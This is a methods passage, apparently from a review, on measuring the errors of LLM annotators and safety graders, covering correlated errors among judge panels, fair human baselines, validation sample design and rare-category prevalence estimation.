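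Most validation samples are also too small to compare error rates across models or attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) validated an old GPT-4 model as a judge on 100 answers and reports 92% agreement with three experts, a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 13.2%. Those rates correspond to 3 false alarms among 62 harmless answers and 5 misses among 38 harmful ones. This is enough evidence to choose the judge over a keyword search, which wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless answers. But eight errors are too few to show whether the judge's error rates are similar across the study's conditions.

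Graders that often disagree on single answers can still support similar conclusions. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before answering, agreement among the automatic graders was only moderate (overall kappa 0.56), but trends averaged over many answers were generally consistent across graders. The research organisation RAND found that automatic graders scoring on a scale were off by 9 to 25 percentage points on average, although the best one did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts.

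### What developers publish about their graders

Developers' own reports contain less of this information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% (±0.73 points) of harmful requests, and the older Claude Opus 5 to 96.34% (±0.16 points). The section on harmful requests does not give an error rate for the grading, and margins like these normally cover only sampling variation.

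The models' different styles are a concern here. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic describes its grading as "deliberately conservative", and many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use. Whether they count as failures depends on the policy. If they don't, a false-alarm rate less than 2 points higher for Fable 5.1 would be enough to produce the whole gap. The pattern is known because Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts and described how the models' behaviour differed.

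OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores should generally not be compared with those in earlier system cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. Its sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks do not give grader error rates. In one jailbreak test, the attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm, as in best-of-N. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, a model that never gave unsafe help would pass a test with 100 attempts only about 90% of the time.

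A near-perfect safety score limits how common the grader's false alarms can be for that model on that test. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on Anthropic's single-message child safety requests, so the grading raised no false alarms on those answers. Such scores can't rule out missed harm, because a grader that passed every answer would also give 100%.

### Testing a judge's reaction to style

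Before comparing models, a team can test its judge by adapting the method of Eiras and colleagues. The team takes about 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers that people have labelled, and has an LLM rewrite each one in the typical style of every model in the comparison, which might be brief, apologetic or full of caveats. Someone has to check that the rewrites kept the harmful content, because the rewriting model may soften it. If the judge then misses 10% of harmful answers in one style and 30% in another, the team knows that its comparison is unreliable and favours models that write in the second style.

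Rewritten answers won't reproduce everything that an attack does to a model's output, so the team also needs human labels for real outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, for each attack. For attacks that keep the best of many attempts, checking the claimed successes takes little labeling. Each claimed success is based on one flagged output, so with 100 requests, a person reads at most 100 outputs for each model and attack to find out how many successes are real. Finding missed harm takes more work, because the team also has to label a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed.

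## Reading agreement between several annotators

Agreement between annotators is evidence of accuracy, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether they make the same mistakes, and the agreement rate alone can't show that. Researchers who use several LLMs usually report how often the models agree, and many treat high agreement as a sign that the labels are right. On some requests, though, the safety judges in the last section agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong.

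### How shared error raises agreement

Suppose two judges grade the same 1,000 answers, half of them harmful. Each judge correctly labels 80% of the harmful answers and 80% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Because there are only two possible labels, the judges also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 64% + 4% = 68% of answers.

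Cohen's kappa adjusts the 68% agreement for chance. Each judge calls half of the answers harmful, so two judges guessing at those rates would agree 50% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance, or (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. When the judges agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or 94%.

If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the share of answers that both get wrong rises by 0.39 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 6.2 percentage points, to 10.2%. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, so the share that each gets wrong alone falls to 9.8%, and both are right on the remaining 70.2%.

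| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 702 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 102 |
| Judges disagree | 320 | 196 |
| Agreement | 68% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Agreed labels that are right | 94% | 87% |
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |

The second pair of judges has higher agreement and kappa than the first, but its judges are no more accurate, and the labels they agree on are less reliable. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) cites a kappa of at least 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement. A team using that standard would accept the second pair and reject the first.

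The difference matters because a common way to save labour is to accept every label that two models agree on and send the rest to a person. If that person is always right, the first pair leaves 40 wrong labels in the data and the second leaves 102, although the second gives the person far fewer labels to check.

Shared errors can also correlate with the groups being compared. If a second LLM made exactly the same mistakes as the hostility annotator, the two would agree on every post, and both sets of labels would show the same false gap between groups A and B.

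### Errors that cancel out of the comparison

Models can share errors for reasons other than their training. If several models read the same extracts and follow the same prompt, they all miss whatever the extracts leave out. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) treats each label as the true value plus two errors, one that all the models share and one specific to the model. Comparing two models' labels cancels the true value and the shared error, so the disagreement rate depends only on the model-specific errors.

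Gun had four open-weight models search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for covenant thresholds, which are numerical limits in a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Some reports had loan contracts attached, and Gun compared the results with and without the thresholds the models found in these attachments. Including them raised the share of reports in which a model found a threshold by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the model, while disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

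Including the attachments had a large effect on a historical trend. The share of reports with a threshold rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when the attachments were left out, but by less than 8 when they were included, because they raised the share most in the early years. This effect could not be seen in the agreement rate. Chance-corrected measures were no better, since kappa rose and Gwet's AC1 fell for every pair of models.

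To find out how often all four models were wrong, Gun had more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of reports in full. They confirmed the threshold in 138 of the 140 reports where all four models had found one, and found a threshold in 16 of the 220 where all four had found none. Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong, and traces all 16 misses to rules that the four models shared. In five of these reports, for example, the threshold was outside the extracts, and in eight it was in a kind of clause that the prompt did not cover.

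The readers were LLMs too, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence for the same reason. Gun labelled 30 clauses by hand without seeing the readers' answers and matched them on 24. The 5% figure also depends on a broad definition of a threshold, and falls to about 1% under the narrowest one. Many of the shared errors therefore came from a mismatch between the prompt and the concept. A fifth model with the same prompt would not have fixed that, but comparing the prompt with the definition line by line might have.

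### What voting promises

The case for taking a majority vote among several judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His jury theorem says that if each judge is right more than half of the time on a yes/no question and the judges err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as judges are added and approaches certainty. If independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three judges and 98% with nine.

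This works because the judges' errors are independent. Suppose instead that the judges are still 80% accurate on average, but one item in ten is misleading, and each judge is right only 20% of the time on those items and about 87% of the time on the rest. A panel of nine then gets almost all of the ordinary items right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong, for an accuracy of about 90%. Adding more judges can't raise it above that, because a larger panel is even more likely to get the misleading items wrong.

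The effective number of judges summarises how much the correlation costs. If the errors of one judge have variance *v*, the average error of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. For *k* judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the variance is (*v*/*k*)(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine independent judges when φ is 0, and as one when φ is 1. In the example with misleading items, φ is 0.25, so nine judges count as three. Adding judges never raises the effective number above 1/φ.

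### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

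The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the effective number of independent judges 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the same judges had erred independently. He repeated the study on three other datasets, including RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two answers.

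| Dataset | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. In the main test, giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an ideal panel whose judges err independently. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

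Some of this correlation comes from the choice of items. Kohli took equal numbers of pairs from the least, middle and most disputed thirds, so the test contains many pairs with no clear answer, for which the most common human label is an unreliable reference. Of the 51 items that every model got "wrong", 36 were in the most disputed third, and on average about 35% of people had chosen the same label as the panel. If nine models all choose a label that a third of people would defend, the method counts this as the same mistake by all nine.

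The effective number stays low even without these items. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, it was 2.67. It was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

Human annotators weren't close to fully independent either. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and found an effective number of independent labels between 4.0 and 5.8, about half of ten, while the models reached about a quarter of nine. This comparison favours people because the reference is the most common human label, so a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer and never appears as a shared error.

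Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of small, varied models did better than a single large judge, which seems to contradict this result. Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average judge, not the best one. Both findings hold in Kohli's main test, where the panel beat the nine judges' average accuracy of about 67.5% by 4.5 points and the best judge by 0.2. A team needs reference labels to identify the best judge, and if it has them, it may do just as well with that judge alone. A team without labels can still use a panel to avoid relying on an unusually bad judge.

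Later work supports the low figure but shows that it depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 judges on the same kinds of sentence pairs and still found an effective number of about 2. When they measured how well the panel's votes reproduced the full split of human opinion, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. The most accurate judges also tended to be redundant, and replacing one or two of them with weaker judges that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

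A panel can be useful even when its effective number of judges is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts each to check product descriptions, for example whether a text supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The 21 model-prompt combinations had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Yet no single combination did better than the majority vote, and an expert who checked 100 unanimous labels overturned none.

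With 100 labels checked, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is well below the 9% in Kohli's main test, where the effective number was similar. The error rate is probably lower here because the product descriptions usually settle the question. The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how many errors there are, so it can't replace a check against human labels.

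### Agreeing with each other and agreeing with people

LLM judges may agree with one another about as much as people do without measuring the same thing as people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLMs scored each of 1,182 answers on three qualities. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

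| Quality scored | Two LLMs | Two people | An LLM and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

The gap between the last two columns is smallest for task quality, the only one of the three with requirements that a rater can verify. On the other two, the LLMs agree with each other as well as people agree with each other, but they agree with people much less.

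Noise alone can't explain this. If LLMs and people were measuring the same quality with independent random errors, an LLM and a person would correlate at about 0.36 on linguistic acceptability, like the other pairs. Dividing the actual correlation of 0.21 by 0.36 estimates how closely the LLMs' shared judgments track people's shared judgments. The estimate is about 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality.

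Mukherjee and colleagues correctly conclude that larger panels converge on the model judges' shared view instead of the human one, but averaging helps more than they suggest. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25. Averaging five judges raised it to about 0.38, compared with 0.43 for a third person. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of judges would reach about 0.40. This is close to the correlation for one person, although an average of many people would also do better than one person.

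The same paper reports a much larger gap for medical advice. When choosing the better of two answers, LLMs had a kappa of 0.45 with each other but only 0.13 with people. The dataset doesn't identify individual annotators, so there is no figure for how well people agreed with one another, and some of the gap may come from noise in the human judgments.

### A fair human baseline

A researcher who compares an LLM with people has to measure both against the same target. Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one pooled label, such as the median, and measure how well the LLM agrees with it. Pooling cancels much of the individual raters' noise, so the pooled label is easier to agree with than any one person. The LLM then looks better than people who were compared only with each other.

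*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In one of its datasets, six people and GPT-4 had rated how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to code) explained the reason for the change. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Comparison | All messages | Most disputed half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the median of six people | 0.75 | 0.63 |
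| Individual people with each other | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One person and the median of the other five | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Against the fairer baseline in the last row, GPT-4 is slightly behind across all messages. It is slightly ahead on the disputed ones, but not significantly. GPT-4 seems to beat people if the researcher compares the first two rows instead.

Mukherjee and colleagues avoided the same mistake by comparing each LLM with individual people. On task quality, comparing each LLM with the average of three people would have raised its correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 correlation between two people.

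Looking only at disputed items is also misleading. Picking items because two raters disagreed on them guarantees that those two will agree poorly, so almost anyone else will look good by comparison. On code summaries that raters disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo agreed moderately well with the pooled label, while the raters' agreement with each other was near zero. He et al. then put a human rater in GPT-4-turbo's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to pick the disputed summaries. That rater also appeared to beat the other two, by an even larger margin than GPT-4-turbo did in the same test.

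Newer models did not consistently do better. On the same commit-message ratings, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.60 to 0.64 with the pooled label, below GPT-4's 0.75. They used prompts from the original studies, though, and might do better with prompts written for them.

The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, has a fair baseline built in. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

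1. Leave out one person. For each item, check whether the LLM or the person left out agrees better with the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
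4. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tested six older LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompt. Results also varied within datasets. In one set of skin images, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape.

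A pass means the LLM matches the group roughly as well as one of its members does. With the allowance for experts, it can match the group somewhat worse and still pass. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for single-label tasks, an LLM that always gives the annotators' majority label gets the best possible score. The test therefore can't detect errors that the LLM shares with most of the annotators, such as the same reaction to a party's name.

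The test also does not show whether errors are even across groups. The hostility annotator could easily pass when compared with people who are each right about 90% of the time in both groups, and it would still produce the false gap.

### What an agreement figure supports

Low agreement supports a firmer conclusion than high agreement. If each item has one correct label and two annotators disagree on 30% of items, at least one is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and average at least 15%. This holds whether or not their errors are correlated. No similar calculation puts an upper limit on the errors of two annotators who agree.

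Agreement between human annotators helps show whether disagreement between models comes from the models or from the codebook. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven LLMs annotated features of rituals, such as synchronous singing. People agreed on that feature almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92, while the average kappa between two LLMs was about 0.27. The category was clear enough for people to apply consistently, so the problem was with the models. If people had also disagreed, the codebook would have been the first thing to fix.

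Disagreement on a particular item is also useful. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where two LLM judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate in the other cases. Sending such items to a person is sensible, as long as the person also checks some of the items on which the judges agreed, because the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors.

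When a category is rare, percentage agreement can be high even though kappa is low. Suppose two annotators each mark 5 posts in 100 as threats, and only one post is on both lists. They agree on 92% of posts, but kappa is only 0.16. Of the 92 posts they agree on, 91 are posts that neither marked, but a study of threats depends on the 9 posts that at least one of them marked.

Repeatability is a narrower property: whether the same model gives the same label when run again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that pair. Yagubyan deliberately used pairs of answers close in quality and varied their order between runs, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary pairs in a fixed order. When repeatability is poor, a single run is noisy,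 and taking the majority verdict from several runs helps.

Good repeatability shows only that chance has little effect on the labels. The Llama models whose labels were influenced by party names were also highly repeatable. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), LLM judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which show two versions of something to different users. Two judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real results. According to the paper, such consensus is reproducible and persuasive, but on this task, out of sample, it is not evidence.

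High agreement between different models supports the claim that replacing one of them with another would change few labels. This is somewhat stronger than repeatability, and a researcher can report it as a robustness check. If the finding is a difference between groups, the check should include rerunning the comparison with each model's labels, because even a few changed labels can matter if they are all in one group. If every model gives the same difference, they may still all be making the same mistake about one of the groups, and only reference labels from both groups can rule that out.

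## Drawing a human-labelled sample and testing for correlated error

A validation sample is a set of items with reference labels that a researcher uses to measure an LLM's errors. A sample that is good enough to estimate overall accuracy may be useless for detecting whether error rates differ between the groups being compared, because it has too few items from one group or leaves out the items where the errors occur. For a common category, a few hundred well-chosen items are enough to detect a large difference in error rates.

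### Drawing the sample

These steps use the earlier example, in which a researcher compares the share of hostile posts in two groups of authors, A and B.

1. **Settle the model, prompt and codebook.** Error rates belong to that combination, and changing any part of it can change them. Settling it early also prevents the researcher from choosing the version that gives the most welcome result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which a deliberate choice of model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects.
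2. **Sample from the posts that the study will analyse, with a known probability for each.** Posts from an old benchmark, or posts that someone picked as clear examples, may have different error rates. Known probabilities also allow the researcher to sample some kinds of post more heavily and correct for it later. A post with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten posts.
3. **Draw a separate sample from each group.** If group B wrote 5% of the posts, a simple random sample of 350 would contain only about 18 of its posts. For a variable such as date, the researcher can divide the data into periods and sample from each.
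4. **Include posts that the LLM left unmarked.** Otherwise the sample can't contain any hostile posts that the LLM missed.
5. **Hide the LLM's labels and the purpose of the comparison from the human labellers.** A labeller who sees the LLM's answer may accept it in doubtful cases, which turns the LLM's mistakes into reference labels. A labeller who knows that the study expects B to be more hostile may read B's posts more harshly. The researcher should mix the two groups' posts together and remove names that should not affect the label, since party names swayed human coders as well as LLMs. Dialect or subject matter may still give the group away.

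### Why flagged posts are not enough

Labelling only the posts that the LLM marked as hostile spares people from reading many harmless posts, but it cannot reveal the hostile posts that the LLM missed. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hostile. The LLM catches 180 hostile posts in A but only 120 in B, perhaps because B's hostility is more sarcastic, and it wrongly marks 40 harmless posts in each group. After people check every marked post and remove the false alarms, the study reports hostility rates of 18% for A and 12% for B, although the true rate is 20% in both. A difference in precision between the groups would not establish that the LLM's error rates differ, because precision also depends on how common hostility is in each group.

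The sample can contain a larger share of marked posts than the full set does, as long as the researcher weights the results. In the original example, the LLM marked 220 of group A's 1,000 posts. If people label 100 marked and 100 unmarked posts, they will find on average 82 hostile posts among the marked ones and 2.6 among the unmarked ones. Counting all 200 posts equally gives a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.84. Counting each marked post as 2.2 posts and each unmarked post as 7.8 gives the true values, 0.90 and 0.95. The sensitivity estimate is still imprecise, because it depends on the roughly two or three hostile posts in the sample that the LLM missed.

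### Testing whether errors follow the comparison

The basic test is to calculate sensitivity and specificity for each group, with a confidence interval for the difference between groups. Both measures are necessary because an LLM can do well on one and poorly on the other. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 LLM judges checked model-written feedback on 366 programs. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

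Comparing two groups can't reveal errors that correlate with a third variable. The LLM might have the same overall specificity in both groups but flag far more harmless posts in election years, which would matter if the study also looked at changes over time.

A regression can test several variables at once, including continuous ones such as date or length. Using only the truly harmless posts, the researcher regresses the LLM's label (hostile or not) on the variables in the main analysis, applying the sampling weights. A second regression does the same for the truly hostile posts. Running the two separately avoids the problem with Ashwin and colleagues' test, which also picks up ordinary shrinkage when the groups' true rates differ.

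The regression that tests for correlated error should start with only the variables in the main analysis. Suppose the LLM flags posts in one dialect too often, and most people who use that dialect are in group B. If the regression includes dialect, the coefficient for group B may be close to zero, and the researcher may conclude that there is no problem. But the comparison between A and B is still biased unless the main analysis also adjusts for dialect. The researcher can add dialect in a second regression to find out why the error rates differ. A regression can also miss patterns that it does not model, such as extra errors on both very short and very long posts.

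Paired edits, like those in the dialect and party-name experiments, test how the LLM reacts to one feature while the meaning stays fixed. Each post serves as its own control, so the test can detect fairly small effects, and it needs no reference labels.

The main weakness of paired edits is that they test only the features someone thought to change. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, tested five LLM judges with controlled pairs of answers. Changing the order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04, while style had an effect of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly because the judges preferred markdown formatting to plain prose. A team that had only swapped the order would have found almost no effect. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, provide a tool for stress-testing judges that can save some of this work.

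The effect found in a paired test can differ from the bias in a study, which also depends on how often each group has the tested feature. If using a dialect raises the false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points, and 60% of group B's harmless posts and 10% of group A's are in that dialect, the two groups' false-alarm rates will differ by 5 points. If both groups used the dialect equally often, it would cause no difference between them. Researchers can use paired edits to find the cause of an error and the sample of real posts to measure how much it biases the study.

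### How many posts to label

Suppose the researcher wants to find out whether specificity is 0.95 in one group and 0.85 in the other. The number of truly harmless posts needed from each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two specificities. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The formula gives 137, and a slightly more exact version gives 140. If 20% of posts are hostile, the researcher has to label 175 posts per group to get 140 harmless ones, or 350 in total.

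Detecting smaller differences takes many more labels. This table uses the more exact version and assumes that 20% of posts in each group are hostile and that the researcher samples at random within each group.

| Difference to detect | Posts needed per group | Posts to label per group | False gap it would cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of 0.95 or 0.85 | 140 harmless | 175 | 8 points |
| Specificity of 0.95 or 0.90 | 435 harmless | 545 | 4 points |
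| Sensitivity of 0.90 or 0.80 | 200 hostile | 1,000 | 2 points |

Because only one post in five is hostile, differences in sensitivity take a larger labelled sample to detect than differences in specificity, but they also bias the comparison less. If the budget is limited, the researcher should first make sure that the sample is large enough to test for differences in specificity.

The earlier validation sample of 50 posts had only 20 harmless posts from each group. With a sample that size, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would detect the difference between 0.95 and 0.85 only about 7% of the time. If the LLM made the expected one false alarm in A and three in B, the 95% confidence interval would run from a false-alarm rate 11 points higher in A to one 31 points higher in B. A finding of "no significant difference in error rates" from such a sample would therefore not rule out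 a large difference.

A more useful test is whether the confidence interval excludes a difference in error rates large enough to overturn the finding. In the example, the LLM's labels show an 8-point gap between the groups, and a 10-point difference in specificity would be enough to produce that gap. If specificity is 0.95 in both groups, a sample with 140 harmless posts from each will usually give an interval of about 5 points either side of zero. That rules out false alarms as the explanation for the whole gap, but they could still explain a third of it.

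### When the category is rare

Policy-violating content on a large platform may account for one view in a thousand or less. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an LLM to estimate the daily share of views that go to such content. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, but the paper works through a case where the true rate is 0.1%.

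If 0.1% of views go to violating content, that is 1,000 views out of a million. An LLM with a sensitivity of 0.90 catches 900 of them. If its specificity is 0.999, meaning a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000 views. More than half of the flagged views are then false alarms, and the measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate.

Tiny differences in specificity can therefore distort a comparison. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% in one country and 0.2% in another, and both countries have a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rates are 0.19% and 0.29%. By the formula above, detecting the difference in false-alarm rates with a simple random sample would take about 23,500 harmless items from each country.

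Researchers can do this with fewer human labels if they sample flagged items more heavily, because every false alarm is a flagged item. About 53% of flagged items in the first country are false alarms, and 69% in the second. If people label 200 flagged items from each country, they can estimate both shares to within about 7 percentage points. The researcher already knows the rate at which the LLM flagged items in each country. Multiplying that rate by the share of false alarms gives the country's false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

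Missed violations are much harder to find. In the example, only 100 of the 998,101 unflagged views are violations, or about one in 10,000. Dobi and colleagues increase the chance of sampling violations by using risk scores from Pinterest's other safety models. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, and they use weights to correct for this in the estimate. In three policy areas, the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone.

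The researcher can let risk scores influence selection too strongly. In a simulation where they influenced it much more strongly, 20% of the sample was violating, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary method, because a few items with a very small chance of selection received very large weights and dominated the result. A similar problem can arise if the risk model and the LLM miss the same kind of violation, such as coded slurs. Few such items will enter the sample, and those that do will make the estimate of sensitivity very unstable.

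If the LLM makes more errors on items with more views, this adds another bias when the study measures views. Suppose 1% of harmless items receive half of the views, and the LLM wrongly flags 0.5% of these popular items but only 0.1% of the rest. A validation sample that gives every item the same chance of selection would put the false-alarm rate at about 0.10%, while the rate per view is 0.30%. The measured share of violating views would be 0.39%, almost four times the true 0.1%, and the false-alarm rate from the validation sample would account for less than a third of the excess. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the validation items with the same probabilities as the main sample and applying the same weights.

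### When the codebook causes the errors

If the errors correlate with the variable being compared, the researcher needs to find their source. An unclear codebook may lead several LLMs to make the same mistake, and people working only from its text may make it too. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) proposes a way to check for this before labelling the full dataset.

They use the confusion matrix, a table of reference labels against LLM labels, to find the categories that the LLM confuses most. They then read five to ten affected documents for each type of confusion and decide which of four explanations fits:

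- The codebook clearly supports the reference label, so the LLM made a mistake.
- The codebook supports the LLM's label, or similar documents have different reference labels, so the reference labels are the problem.
- The codebook is incomplete or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The codebook leaves open a question about the concept itself, which the researchers would have to settle with a new rule.

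Tai and Li revise the codebook only for the third reason, and test the revision on documents they did not use to write it.

One of Tai and Li's two cases is a 12-category codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan. Llama 3.3 labelled 30% of the reports in the category "other" as assassinations. The definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but under a note in the codebook, the label applied when "a body is found with bullet wounds or other marks of violence". The entry for "other" gave little guidance on when to use it. After they clarified both entries, Llama's F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on new documents.

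Gemma 4, a model from a different company, had trouble with the same boundary, and the revised codebook raised its F1 score for "other" by 0.05. Before the revision, comparing the two models would not have exposed the problem. If reports of unexplained bodies came mostly from one province, both models would have counted too many assassinations there.

Human labellers may not solve this either. Tai and Li's other case is a codebook for politicians' claims of credit after European summits. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders working from the published text reached only about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some hard cases in discussion without writing down the rule. A researcher who hires new people to produce reference labels should therefore have them discuss a few practice items first, and add whatever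 they decide to the codebook the LLM receives.

A revision can help one model and hurt another. Tai and Li clarified the summit codebook based on Gemma's errors, which raised Gemma's F1 score for one category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. They note that a higher F1 score shows better agreement with the reference labels, not that the new definition is right. A researcher comparing groups should measure the error rates again on fresh items after the final revision, because the new wording was written to fit the old items.

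In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of an LLM's error comes from the task itself. A second pair of people, who did not help create the reference labels, label items using the same instructions as the LLM. The method then divides the LLM's errors according to how often the people and the LLM make errors of the same type. If both make a type of error on 10% of items, the method attributes half of the LLM's errors of that type to the task. The result would be the same whether the errors were on the same items or completely different ones, so a researcher looking for shared errors should compare the two sets of labels item by item.

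### Variation between prompts and models

Researchers often check a result by repeating it with other prompts and models, which measures a source of uncertainty that ordinary confidence intervals leave out. Messing had three LLM judges grade 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using several versions of the grading prompt. Differences between the judges, including their different reactions to particular answers and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, so rephrasing the prompt many times for a single judge would have missed most of the uncertainty.

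Recent models can differ greatly from one another. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Claude Opus 4.6 had a sensitivity 14 points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. A team that switches models during a study therefore needs a new validation sample.

More data does not reduce this kind of uncertainty. When Messing used judges to compare pairs of chatbot answers, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. As the data grew, the intervals narrowed around that one judge's average rather than the target value. Averaging over several judges and prompts corrected the problem. For the safety benchmark, Messing projects that using three judges with three prompts would give a standard error 49% lower than using one judge with one prompt.

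However, the target value in the chatbot test was the average of all the judges and prompts, not the verdict of human voters. If the judges share a bias, an interval can reliably contain that average and still be far from the truth. Averaging over judges and prompts reduces the errors specific to each, and adding items reduces sampling noise, but neither affects the shared bias.

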